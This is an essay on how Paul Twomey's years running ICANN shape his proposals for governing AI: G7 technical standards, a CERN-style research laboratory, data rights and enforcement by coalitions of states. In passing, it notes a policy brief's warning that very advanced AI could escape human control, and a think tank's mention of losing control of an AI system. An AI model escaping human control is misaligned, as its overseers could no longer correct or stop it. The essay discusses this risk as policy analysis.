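# Paul Twomey on internet governance as a guide to governing AI

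## ICANN and what Twomey draws from running it

Paul Twomey is an Australian former official who ran the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. He now writes about digital policy and AI governance, mostly with the economist Dennis Snower. People who want international rules for AI often look to the internet for a precedent, because private companies build both technologies, both cross borders, and no single state can write the rules for everyone. ICANN is one of the few organisations that have made worldwide rules for such a technology and got companies to follow them.

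Arguments about ICANN are usually about who should make the rules. In multilateral governance, governments make them alone, as in a treaty or most United Nations bodies, while in multistakeholder governance they share the work with companies, technical experts and civil society. ICANN is the standard example of multistakeholder governance, and Twomey spent much of his time there defending it against governments that preferred a multilateral body.

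Twomey came to ICANN from government. He wrote his Cambridge doctorate on the search for a stable international order between 1919 and 1941, the years of the League of Nations, and in the late 1990s he headed Australia's National Office for the Information Economy. When the United States published its draft plan for what became ICANN, Australia was the only country to send a formal public response, he recalled in *AUSeries* (2020), a profile by APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific. Australia roughly called the plan a "good idea" but wanted it to be far more international and open to all. In February 1999 ICANN (1999) named him chairman of its Governmental Advisory Committee, through which governments advise ICANN's board. His task included designing the committee's structure, which did not yet exist. ICANN's history pages list him as the committee's chair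 from 1999 to 2002 and as ICANN's chief executive from 2003 to 2009. He and Snower now co-chair the Global Initiative for Digital Empowerment, according to *Coalition-Based AI Governance for Middle Powers*, the Global Solutions Initiative's notice for a talk they gave in April 2026.

### The root and the US government

Computers find each other by number, and the domain name system (DNS) turns names into numbers, working from right to left. To find example.org, a computer queries a root server for the location of the .org servers, then queries those servers for the location of example.org. The DNS root is the single, short list from which every domain name on the public internet is looked up. It contains the top-level domains, such as .com, .org or .ru, and the servers that answer for each. An operator called a registry runs each top-level domain, and other companies, called registrars, sell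 names to the public.

For years one computer scientist, Jon Postel, looked after much of this under a US government contract. According to ICANN, the US government committed itself in 1998 to handing the job to a new non-profit corporation with global participation. Jotwell, a legal journal, lists three agreements that tied the young ICANN to the Department of Commerce: a memorandum of understanding, a research agreement and a contract for the record-keeping behind names and numbers. Twomey had said several times that he expected US control to pass to ICANN when the memorandum ran out in 2006, but in 2005 the US government announced that it would keep its "historic role" in authorising changes to the root. A new agreement in 2009 ended US government reviews of ICANN against the government's own criteria. The last contract lapsed in October 2016, ending US oversight ten years later than Twomey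 had expected.

### How a rule gets made

In July 2003, four months into the job, Twomey described to the US Senate how ICANN had handled one policy problem (Twomey, in *Testimony of Dr. Paul Twomey Before U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce*). He said ICANN had opened the sale of domain names to competition in 1999. The number of accredited registrars had since grown from five to 168 and prices had fallen by about 80 percent, but customers still had trouble moving a name from one registrar to another. In 2001 the part of ICANN that represented the domain name industry and its users set up a task force, which worked for more than a year and produced 29 recommendations. The council responsible for generic names such as .com accepted them unanimously. ICANN then sent them to the Governmental Advisory Committee, as it had to whenever a proposal affected public policy, and the governments asked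 ICANN to adopt them unchanged. In April 2003 the Board adopted all 29, and staff began rewriting the contracts with registries and registrars to put them into effect.

Twomey's Senate testimony also describes a more contested case. VeriSign, the company that runs .com and .net, wanted to sell places in a queue for names whose owners might let them expire. Registrars already sold a similar service, without any guarantee of success, and they fought the plan. By Twomey's account, most of the ICANN community opposed it too. The Board approved it anyway for a twelve-month trial, reasoning that customers should have the choice. Two lawsuits followed, and the change still needed the Department of Commerce's approval. Although this decision concerned one company's new service rather than a general policy, it shows that "bottom-up" at ICANN means that participants make proposals and raise objections,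 but the Board decides and can go against most of those who spoke.

The public does not elect that Board. Under the 2003 rules, a Nominating Committee picked the majority of directors, and the bodies that develop policy picked the rest. In its first round, the committee chose eight people from more than a hundred candidates. ICANN had once let individual internet users elect five directors by region. Marilyn Cade, who took part in ICANN's founding, said at an ICANN anniversary session (2018) that the experience convinced people that direct elections "were really not going to work".

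Governments have strong influence over ICANN's Board through its Governmental Advisory Committee, but they cannot veto the Board's decisions. For the committee's first meeting, Twomey wrote to every communications minister in the world and, as he remembered it, got 37 or 38 replies. By 2024 the committee had 182 members, according to the Global Governance Project (2024). The Board must take the committee's advice into account and explain any decision that departs from it. If no government formally objects to a piece of advice, the Board needs at least 60 percent of its votes to reject it, according to Digital Watch's *GAC discussions on issues related to ICANN accountability and new ICANN bylaws*. In 2005 Twomey said he knew of no case in which the governments had not got what they asked for, but in 2011 the Board approved .xxx, a domain for pornography, against the committee's advice.

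Someone who loses has three options. They can complain to an ombudsman about unfair treatment. They can file a request for reconsideration with the Board, arguing that staff broke ICANN's policy or that the Board overlooked material information. Or they can use the Independent Review Process (IRP), in which outside arbitrators hear claims that ICANN broke its own articles of incorporation or bylaws. Complaints about ICANN's accountability often start with the limits of this process. The arbitrators judge only whether ICANN followed its rules, not whether it decided well, and a claimant who wins may get less than they hoped for. In a case recorded in ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2024), the arbitrators found violations, called them "procedural rather than substantive in nature", and left it to the Board to work out the remedy.

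### Where compliance comes from

ICANN relies on contracts. It has no treaty behind it and no power to fine a company that has never dealt with it. In *ICANN prez delivers internet vision*, an interview with the journalist Kieren McCarthy (2005), Twomey said ICANN had over 500 contracts. Each one, he explained, obliges the registry or registrar to follow "consensus policy", meaning whatever policy the ICANN community later agrees through the procedure in the bylaws. The company does not have to sign again for each new policy. The 29 recommendations on transfers reached every registrar this way, without any parliament voting on them.

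Companies accept such a clause because they depend on the root, the one list that everybody's computers consult. A business that wants its names to work everywhere needs an entry in the root, and a business that wants to sell .com names needs accreditation from ICANN. Someone could set up a rival root, but hardly anyone would see the names in it, and a website that most of the world cannot reach has little value.

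Twomey thought governments had no real substitute for ICANN. National laws would stop at the border, and he told McCarthy that a treaty covering every country and binding all the companies involved was "political fantasy land", because the internet "fundamentally was built through private contract". As head of an organisation under threat, he had an interest in saying so, but two decades later no such treaty exists.

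His argument is limited because the contracts give ICANN leverage over generic names but little else. The operators of country domains, such as .fr and .ru, tended to regard themselves as sovereign. Chris Disspain, who ran Australia's domain, recalled at ICANN's anniversary session that many of them came to early meetings only to make sure that "absolutely nothing happened".

### The case against a body of governments

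In December 2003 Twomey went to Geneva for the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN meeting where several developing countries objected to how the internet was run. Guards escorted him out. He said in MIT Technology Review's *Domain Master* (2004) that the organisers had promised open meetings and then closed them to non-members. At ICANN, by contrast, anybody could attend, speak and read the documents. He argued that a body in which only governments decide would "fracture, weaken, and politicize" work that engineers, companies, academics and governments had so far done together.

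Twomey complained that people at the summit used "internet governance" for everything from spam to taxation. He divided the issues into four layers (technical coordination, law, economic development, and society and culture) and placed ICANN only in the first. According to APNIC, he made the same point to Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, in March 2004, using three maps. The first showed the world's borders, the second its telecommunication cables, and the third the networks of the internet, which had no borders. Twomey told Annan that their shared problem was how to make the third map work with the first. He later described a layer of shared technical protocols between the layers of cables and content, both of which governments have long regulated. He said ICANN's only concern was that nobody should break the protocols.

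This picture is shrewd because it leaves governments almost everything they care about and asks them to accept an advisory seat on a single thin layer. It does not answer the complaint about American power, since the US government held a special position in that layer until 2016 while other governments advised. Twomey replied in 2004 that ICANN existed precisely to take these functions out of US hands. That was the plan, but it took another twelve years to complete. The boundary between the layers has also shifted since he drew it. CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* (2026) argues that states increasingly exercise power over the internet's core resources through security policy and criminal law, while ICANN and its procedures remain formally intact.

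Twomey also addressed why anyone should accept ICANN's authority. *Building a global Internet for all* (Twomey, 2004), a set of slides for a Swedish conference, lays out four steps by which an international institution comes about: a community of experts forms, it settles on values and broad objectives, working rules grow up around them, and an institution follows. In the internet's case, the experts already agreed that they wanted a single network on which every machine could reach every other. They held that legitimacy came from open participation and the value of what people contributed, "rather than power". In Twomey's account, ICANN came last and formalized an agreement that engineers had reached long before.

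### Ukraine's request in 2022

The war in Ukraine tested ICANN's narrow mandate. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN to revoke .ru, its Cyrillic equivalent .рф, and .su, the old domain of the Soviet Union. He also asked it to help cancel the security certificates of sites under those domains and to shut down root servers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg. A separate request went to RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates addresses in Europe, to withdraw the addresses of its Russian members. The measures were meant to stop propaganda. The Tony Blair Institute's *Revitalising Global Internet Governance* (2022) estimates that they would have blocked around five million sites, and specialists told CNN (2022) that they could have devastating consequences for ordinary Russians, including dissidents.

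ICANN refused within days. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, wrote that no one actor could shut the internet down, and that ICANN's mission did not extend to punishment or sanctions "regardless of the provocations". The second reason carries more weight, because it is possible to remove a country's domain from the root. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* observed that nothing in Marby's letter ruled out retiring .su one day under the proper policies. But for country domains, Marby explained, ICANN mainly checks requests from authorised parties inside the country concerned, and the agreed policies give it no power to disconnect a domain on its own initiative, let alone at the request of another state.

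He added that a change in this practice would do "devastating and permanent" damage to trust in the system. Everyone uses the one root partly because nobody expects to be removed from it in a dispute. If it were used as a weapon even once, many governments would have a reason to build their own. According to Georgia Tech's summary of his work, the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller counts the refusal as evidence that ICANN has stayed neutral since it became independent of the United States. That neutrality would have been much harder to believe in if the Department of Commerce had still been in charge of the root.

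### The lesson Twomey draws

Twomey's most recent statement of what ICANN taught him comes from United Nations University's *Rethinking Multilateralism Through Multi-Stakeholder Governance*, an interview recorded at a workshop in January 2025. He looks for a way to combine the multilateral and multi-stakeholder models, which he had once set against each other, with governments setting goals and building consensus while business, science, technical experts and civil society help carry the goals out. The interview is about "complex global challenges" in general, not AI in particular.

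At ICANN, the technical and commercial groups propose, the Board decides and governments advise. In the 2025 version, governments come first. The change probably has more to do with the kind of problem being addressed than with a loss of faith in ICANN. ICANN never needed governments to set its main goal because engineers had already settled it, and Twomey always accepted that governments had a larger role outside the protocol layer. Most global problems lie outside that layer, and few have a community of experts who already agree on what they want.

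His work on AI gives governments a large part too. With co-authors, he has proposed an international research laboratory and technical standards to support principles that governments had already agreed on. By 2026 he had given up on worldwide agreement as a starting point. In *Coalition-Based Digital Governance in the Era of AI*, Snower and Twomey call global coordination "infeasible" and propose coalitions of states instead.

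## Technical standards and an international research body for AI

Twomey's proposals for standards and a laboratory come from *Towards Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (Gerundino, Hearn and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief that he wrote in May 2024 with Snower and six others. The brief is addressed to the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States, Japan and Germany. It lists its eight authors alphabetically and doesn't state who wrote what, so nobody can credit a particular proposal to Twomey alone.

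The G7 already had broad rules from the Hiroshima AI Process, which it launched in 2023 under Japan's presidency. They consist of eleven voluntary principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The brief makes four recommendations for putting these into practice. One is for the G7 to make human-centred values part of the training of AI developers, and another concerns control over personal data. The other two, on standards and a new international laboratory, are the most concrete.

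### How a principle would become a standard

A technical standard is an agreed description of how to make, measure or manage something. Checking whether something meets a standard, by testing, inspection or certification, is called conformity assessment. Construction, health care and electrical engineering have long relied on both. Laws often set a goal and leave the details to a standard.

Gerundino and colleagues saw no need for a new standards body. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, already ran a joint committee on AI, SC 42, which had published 25 standards and was developing 31 more, according to the brief. But standards work is "bottom-up", AI was changing at "breakneck speed", and technical, social and ethical questions were arising faster than committees could resolve them.

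Their remedy was a special G7 advisory group. It would consult international experts, bodies such as the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a policy forum of mostly rich countries) and people able to speak for the Global South. It would then choose a few high-priority projects, define them at workshops and bring them to the standards organisations, which would stay independent and take up a project only "if appropriate". Italy's national standards body offered to run the group's secretariat. Gerundino works at that body's research centre, so the offer was not disinterested, but it did mean that somebody was ready to start.

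The brief uses the first clause of the G7 code as an example. Under that clause, developers should "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks", using both internal and independent external testing. A company could do almost anything and claim to have complied. A standard would set out the types of risk and the criteria for assessing them, the methods of testing or inspection, the documents a developer must keep, the way to evaluate results, and the certification scheme. If the risk is that a model helps someone make a chemical weapon, the standard would have to specify which tests to run, who runs them, how much help is too much, and who may sign the certificate.

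All this assumes that somebody knows how to measure the risk. A standard can spread a good test quickly, but a committee cannot create one by negotiation. In Twomey's account of the internet, engineers agreed on what they wanted before any institution existed, but AI experts are still arguing about the tests. A year after the brief, Ansgar Koene of the accounting firm EY was still calling for reliable, repeatable ways to assess AI systems, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025).

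### Consensus twice over

The authors wanted such a standard to rest on "a double level of consensus", among stakeholders and across countries. In ISO, each country has one national standards body, where companies, researchers, consumer groups and officials first work out a common position. The national bodies then have to agree with one another.

The brief does not mention ICANN, but its procedure has much in common with ICANN's. In both, people who will be affected by a rule draft it, and governments have influence without a veto. But governments take part at different stages. ICANN's task force had finished its 29 recommendations on domain transfers before the governments saw them, whereas the G7 group would help choose the subjects at the start. The G7 sequence is close to the one Twomey favoured in 2025, in which governments set the goals.

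The larger difference comes after adoption. ICANN's recommendations bound every registrar by contract, whereas an ISO standard gains force only when a law refers to it or when customers and insurers insist on it. European Union product laws regularly give standards this role by stating essential requirements, which the Commission then asks European standards bodies to fill in with voluntary standards. Gerundino and colleagues expected the same to happen under the EU's AI Act. They offered no equivalent at G7 level, so their process would set standards for companies without giving them a reason to comply.

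### Standards since the brief

In December 2020, ISO listed six published SC 42 standards and 22 in development. By June 2026, it listed 43 published and 49 in development.

The published documents include a standard for AI management systems and another for the auditors who certify them. Certification covers an organisation's procedures for handling AI, not whether a given model is safe. The brief's complaint about speed has held up well, since the work closest to its example was unfinished in June. A framework for designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems and guidance on the risks of generative AI were in draft, and work on red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) had barely begun. Even the amendment adding generative AI to the committee's basic vocabulary was still a draft, three and a half years after the launch of ChatGPT.

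The G7 does not appear to have created the advisory group. A rival idea came from the industry in June 2026, when the heads of several AI companies joined the G7 leaders at their summit in Evian. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged the leaders to agree if governments and civil society took part and compliance was mandatory. Its model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. A country that ignores those standards risks being blacklisted in the financial markets. The threat works for the same reason as ICANN's contracts, because hardly anyone can manage outside the system. Neither the 2024 brief nor the companies' offer identified anything in AI that would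 make exclusion a similar threat.

### The Hiroshima Process after 2024

The G7 chose a lighter instrument than certification for its own code of conduct. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, it asked the OECD for a way to monitor how companies applied the code voluntarily, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). In February 2025, the OECD launched a questionnaire in which companies describe how they manage risk, and it publishes their answers.

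The first round produced 25 reports, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among others. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) released a simpler version aimed at smaller firms, with questions that depend on whether an organisation develops models, builds applications or only uses AI. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it. By 19 November the OECD had published 35 reports under the new version, bringing the total to 60. They come from the large American developers as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea. The French developer Mistral had promised a report but not yet delivered one. No Chinese company appears on the list.

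The OECD does not check what companies write, and it warns that a listing is not a certification. da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025), in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, noted that a firm could submit false information or describe poor practices and still receive the Hiroshima brand. They still considered the framework the best option available, because the United States and its leading developers had accepted it. They wanted governments to require reporting and a council of different stakeholders to review the answers.

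The reports do help show what a standard would add. Of 31 organisations in the first batch under the new version, 26 build or deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight described assessing the whole arrangement, including the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach. The G7 code lists the effects of tool use among the risks that developers should consider, but it does not include a method for assessing them, which a standard could provide.

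Meanwhile the leaders' attention moved elsewhere. Shamir and Khullar (2025) complained in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that leaders at the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, talked mainly about adopting AI and competing in it. The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), issued at Evian, referred frontier AI to finance ministers, central bankers and a group of cybersecurity experts, and did not mention the Hiroshima Process. Officials have kept the process going. The Friends Group, a wider circle of supporters, adopted an action plan in Tokyo in March 2026, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's page *Hiroshima AI Process*.

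### A laboratory on the model of CERN

The brief's most ambitious proposal is the Research Organization for General Intelligence (ROGI). Its purpose would be "developing, understanding, steering, and distributing human and superhuman level AI". Gerundino and colleagues modelled it on the Human Genome Project and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. ROGI would have a central body in which states are represented, its own large computing resources, and partners among universities, companies and regulators. The G7, or some of its members, would start it and then invite the G20 and everyone else.

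They set out three milestones. A task force, or a body such as the OECD, would first study feasibility, covering aims, structure, possible partners and cost. The founding members would then adopt a charter, commit money or equipment and publish a research plan. Finally, ROGI would share its results and develop benchmarks that regulators could use. Its research would cover human-level systems that people can steer, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and alignment (making a model pursue the goals its designers intend).

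The case for ROGI starts from the fact that a few large companies drive AI development. The authors believed that the pursuit of profit and power makes those companies take more risk. A public laboratory could act as a counterweight by giving its technology to many firms. They also argued that scientific collaboration could make development safe without holding it back, as regulation might.

The argument about concentration is the better of the two, because published research and shared models do let others build AI systems. But the brief would restrict access to models "deemed to pose threats", and the most capable models are the most likely to fall under that rule, so ROGI would do least to offset the companies' power where they are strongest. The safety argument depends on ROGI's researchers feeling less pressure to hurry than company researchers do. Perhaps they would, but a laboratory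 meant to rival the companies has to keep up with them, and any care it took would not restrain anyone outside it.

### What it would cost and who would join

The brief gives no budget and leaves the amount to the feasibility study. For a sense of scale, it cites the AI Alliance, a group launched by IBM and Meta, and its $80 billion in annual research funding. That figure appears to be the total that members spend on their own research, rather than money for a shared laboratory. ICFG, a European think tank with a more detailed plan for a "CERN for AI", asked for €35 billion. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage supports the general idea but considers its biggest obstacle to be the lack of a detailed plan, especially one that fits the incentives of companies and states. ROGI also lacks such a plan.

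The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). A G7 laboratory would therefore need the United States to help pay for a competitor to its own companies. CERN never faced this problem to the same degree, because no country was earning money from the particles it studied.

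Events in 2026 gave countries more reason to found a shared laboratory but weakened the case for founding it through the G7. On 12 June, days before the Evian summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes how this pushed the other members to seek independence from the United States. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that leaders at the summit discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to American models. The US government would still control that access.

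Abecassis and colleagues argued that mid-sized economies could build competitive models without the United States or China if they pooled their computers, data and researchers. They noted that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than these two. They conceded that keeping up with the most advanced models would probably take far more investment.

### Europe's smaller version

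No government appears to have adopted ROGI. The closest project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes an open, non-profit research laboratory for work that is too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for universities. It starts with more than €1 billion in funding, including €800 million over five years from private partners such as the chipmaker AMD. The participating states plan to add 100 million hours of computing on graphics chips each year. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

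A hundred million chip-hours a year equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw a little over 20 megawatts. The single campus planned in Abu Dhabi that Shamir and Khullar mention would draw 1,000 megawatts. EFAI could do valuable research with 11,400 chips, especially if it finds methods that need less computing, but it cannot match the largest companies by building the same things.

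EFAI also differs from CERN in ways that matter to campaigners for a European equivalent. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, attribute CERN's success partly to a binding treaty, funding that can last for decades, and purely public money that keeps industry at a distance. EFAI has private founders and a five-year horizon. ROGI would not have been purely publicly funded either, since it was to draw on commitments from industry as well as states.

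EFAI's stated aims are to keep talent in Europe, produce start-ups there and strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty. ROGI was supposed to reach the whole world, with particular attention to the Global South. Three G7 members have joined EFAI, but the United States, Japan, Canada and Britain are not among its founders.

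## Control over personal data and enforcement by a coalition of states

The fourth recommendation of the 2024 G7 brief concerns the people whose data AI companies use. Snower and Twomey (2022) had already made the argument for it at length in *Empowering Digital Citizens*, as leaders of the Global Initiative for Digital Empowerment, a group of researchers, businesspeople, internet engineers and former officials.

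### Who pays for a free service

In an ordinary market, producers earn money by satisfying the customers who pay them. Many online services are free to their users. Advertisers, political campaigners and others pay instead, in return for personal data and a chance to influence what users buy or how they vote. Snower and Twomey call this "third-party funded digital barter", in which users trade information and attention for a service that a third party funds. The provider therefore has more reason to please the third party than the user. Snower and Twomey put the market for this influence at more than $515 billion in 2022.

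Users formally agree to all this. But the terms for one person's phone apps can easily exceed 250,000 words, according to a 2016 estimate quoted in the report, and anyone who refuses them loses services that much of social and working life now depends on. Even someone who read the terms carefully would probably share too much. Snower and Twomey cite work by the economist Acemoglu and colleagues, who pointed out that one person's data reveals something about similar people. If a company can already guess your income and politics from your friends' data, you gain little by withholding your own, and your friends are in the same position.

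Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, has argued that data is so plentiful that it is almost worthless, and that the scarce talent of network designers creates most of the value. Snower and Twomey reply that nobody can measure what users contribute as long as they work for free. They add that employers pay wages even though one employee's labour is also a tiny part of a global supply chain. The reply is only partly convincing, because losing one person's search history would hardly affect Google, so users probably have bargaining power only in very large groups, if they have any.

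Their claim that users give up far more than they receive is weaker. They infer it from the companies' immense profits, but a company can profit greatly from a service that is worth even more to its users.

### Three remedies

Snower and Twomey think privacy law, competition law and rules on harmful content treat only the symptoms of digital barter. They compared the EU's Digital Services Act, then a draft, to limits on what the masters of serfs may do. Two years later, Gerundino and colleagues asked the G7 for three changes meant to address the underlying cause.

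The 2022 plan would give people control over who uses their data. A person's name, address, date of birth, fingerprints and similar facts would be kept in a record that the person controls and a trusted institution vouches for. Companies could not lawfully take such data from anywhere else. Snower and Twomey give the examples of European hotels, which must copy a guest's details from the identity card, and border officers, who must read them from the passport even if other sources contain the same facts. An AI company opening an account for a new customer would have to consult her record and accept her terms.

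A footnote likens the single record to the DNS root, which reflects Twomey's years at ICANN. The comparison is weak in one respect, because almost every website needs the root, while an advertiser can manage without an official record. Snower and Twomey concede that a company could attach a profile to a device and target its owner without knowing who the owner is. They want legislation to close this gap, as governments legislate against tax evasion. The law would therefore have to make advertisers depend on the record, whereas the technology already made websites depend on ICANN.

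Gerundino and colleagues also want people to have a right to bargain through representatives, as workers do through trade unions, because hardly anyone could negotiate with a large technology company alone. For example, a representative of two million users of a photo service might let the company store their pictures but charge it for training an image model on them. Under the 2022 plan, the company would have to listen because it needs its users' official records to run their accounts, and the representative could attach conditions about the photos to those records. But if the talks failed, the company could close the accounts, which might hurt the users more than the company.

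The remaining remedy is a duty of care over inferred data, meaning what a company works out about people without being told, such as psychological traits deduced from their searches. Gerundino and colleagues would require companies to use such data only in the person's "best interests", as doctors must with what they learn about patients. An AI assistant that inferred from a user's questions that he was depressed could suggest where to find help, but its maker could not sell the inference to an insurer. The 2022 report allows exceptions in the public interest, such as reporting suspected abuse. It also rejects the defence that sharing intimate data widely benefits people by bringing them better-targeted advertising.

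This duty of care is probably the most useful of the three because it would protect even people who never look at a settings page or join a bargaining group. Twomey has said that people must also step up for their own rights, according to the Dukakis Institute's *AIWS City discussion with Paul Twomey*, but few people have the time.

### Harms that do not depend on personal data

In *A Human-Centred Digital Future*, which he wrote alone, Twomey (2023) argued that advances in AI had made control over personal data more necessary. Gerundino and colleagues went much further, calling people's lack of control "the core enabler for unethical AI" and arguing that it allows most misuses of the technology.

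The claim fits some of the harms they list. A company cannot profile a minority, or aim a political message at one anxious voter, without data about those people. The claim fits deepfakes only partly. Someone who fakes a politician's voice needs recordings of it, and the 2022 plan counts voice signatures as official data, but a criminal who copies the voice from a public video will not ask for permission.

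Other harms on the list have little to do with personal data. An army can build an autonomous weapon that recognises tanks, and a propagandist can have a model write a thousand false news stories without knowing anything about the readers. Data rights would not stop someone from using a capable model to plan a chemical attack or break into a hospital's computers either. Such a model can learn chemistry and programming from textbooks, research papers and code, and would be almost as capable in both if everyone had withheld their private data. The brief also warns that very advanced AI could escape human control, a danger that comes from a system's capabilities and goals.

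Gerundino and colleagues also say in the brief that control over data is "not a panacea", but that unethical uses will probably grow without it. This caveat is easier to defend than the claim itself. One possible defence of the claim, which they do not make, is that developers need human writing to train their models, so an organised public could demand safety measures in exchange. But the representatives would then have to bargain on behalf of everyone whom a model might harm, and most of those people would not be their clients.

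### From the United Nations to a coalition

In the 2022 report, Snower and Twomey wrote that data crosses borders but is regulated by governments, and they saw no obvious forum where governments could agree on such rules. They expected open, democratic societies to go first and others to follow, as the industrial revolution had begun in Britain and spread. But their group, the Global Initiative for Digital Empowerment, also asked the United Nations to adopt its principles in the Global Digital Compact, a worldwide agreement on digital cooperation.

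In the abstract of their May 2026 coalition paper, Snower and Twomey argue that existing rules are poorly suited to AI's "autonomy, compositionality, and concentration dynamics". The abstract does not define these terms. Autonomy probably means that AI systems act with less and less supervision. Compositionality probably means that developers assemble them from models, data and tools from different companies, which makes it hard to know whom to blame when something goes wrong. Concentration probably means that a few companies control the most capable models.

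The abstract starts from the failure of global coordination. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) attributes this failure to the United States and China putting national advantage before cooperation, international institutions lacking technical skill and enforcement power, and governments disagreeing even about basic facts. It concludes that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis, such as a financial failure or the loss of control over an AI system. Bella Wilkinson, a Chatham House researcher, argued for coalitions at a summit in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026), she considered universal consensus unattainable but thought that groups of states could still agree on priorities.

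A single government can pass strict rules, but a foreign company may leave a small market rather than redesign its product to comply. The 2022 report adds that the largest digital companies can shift profits between countries and afford a lot of lobbying.

Snower and Twomey want coalitions to fill this gap. They direct the proposal mainly at middle powers, states other than the United States and China that have real economic and diplomatic weight. In its notice for their April 2026 seminar, the Global Solutions Initiative urged these states to use "the tools and influence they already have" to turn agreed principles into enforceable national policies. Policy advisers and advocates at a closed meeting in Ottawa also favoured a middle-power coalition, perhaps under Canadian leadership, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Some of them doubted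 that the United States was acting in good faith on AI safety.

### Control, accountability and protection

The coalition's rules would follow a framework that Snower and Twomey call Control, Accountability, Protection (CAP). They name the three parts in the abstract without explaining them, but their earlier work suggests what they may mean. Control would mean that people decide, individually or through representatives, who may use their data and for what. Accountability would mean that outsiders can check what a company has done and hold it responsible for the results. The earlier proposals rely on audits and public oversight for this. Protection would include at least the duty of care.

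To implement CAP, they propose "interoperable standards, data-control infrastructure, and coordinated enforcement". Interoperable standards would let a company that meets one member's requirements meet the others' without repeating the work. The infrastructure could resemble the official records of the 2022 plan. On this reading, CAP deals with profiling and manipulation much better than with a model that helps someone make a weapon. It would cover dangerous capabilities only if the standards included tests for them, and the abstract does not mention such tests.

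Three "guardrails" are meant to make companies comply: trade-based compliance, soft-power monitoring and hard-power sanctions. The abstract gives no details of how they work, so the following example combines its terms with the 2022 plan and existing rules from elsewhere.

Suppose a Californian company wants to sell an AI assistant in a coalition of Canada, Australia and Brazil. Trade-based compliance presumably means the company must follow the coalition's rules to sell there. The EU already does something similar with its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to the Policy Center for the New South, the GDPR applies to organisations anywhere in the world that handle EU personal data, and it lets data flow freely only to countries with adequate protection, such as Japan and the United Kingdom. The Californian company might have to show that its assistant met a common standard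 before the first sale. It is unclear from the abstract who would write that standard, who would test the assistant, and whether one certificate would be valid in all three countries.

A woman in Toronto then signs up. If the coalition had built the 2022 data system, the company would take her details from her official record, on terms her representative had negotiated. The assistant reads her email and infers that she is short of money. The company may use this inference to warn her about an unpaid bill but may not sell it to a lender.

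If the company sells it anyway, soft-power monitoring should expose the sale. Soft power usually means influence through reputation and persuasion, so the phrase probably refers to public reporting, audits and criticism. Who would do the monitoring and whether they could demand the company's internal records are also unspecified.

If bad publicity changed nothing, hard-power sanctions would follow, most likely fines and exclusion from the market. With coordinated enforcement, a company that wronged one customer in Toronto could also lose its business in Sydney and São Paulo. Snower and Twomey also promise redress "across jurisdictions", so the customer should be able to get compensation from a company based abroad. The abstract does not specify which court or agency would order it, whether one member could block a sanction, or where the company could appeal.

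The company would obey only if joining were better for it than staying outside and following the rules were better than cheating in secret. *The AI regulator's dilemma*, an essay on how to bring AI developers under common rules, sets out both conditions. Suppose that selling such inferences would earn the company $10 million and that the monitors had a one-in-five chance of catching it. Leaving aside the cost of concealment, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million to deter cheating, because a one-in-five chance of losing $50 million costs $10 million on average. If the chance of detection fell to one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million. Detection would be hard, since outsiders can see which products a company sells but cannot easily see what inferences about people it makes on its own servers.

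The other condition is harder for a coalition to meet than it was for ICANN, because an AI company that leaves can still sell to the rest of the world.

### Risks and countries outside the coalition

Many of AI's dangers cross borders, but a coalition's rules apply only within its member states. The Californian company could sell a carefully tested assistant in Canada and a less carefully tested one elsewhere, and a criminal abroad could use the second to attack a Canadian hospital. Members can use access to their markets to influence what the company sells to them, but this gives them much less influence over what it does for other customers.

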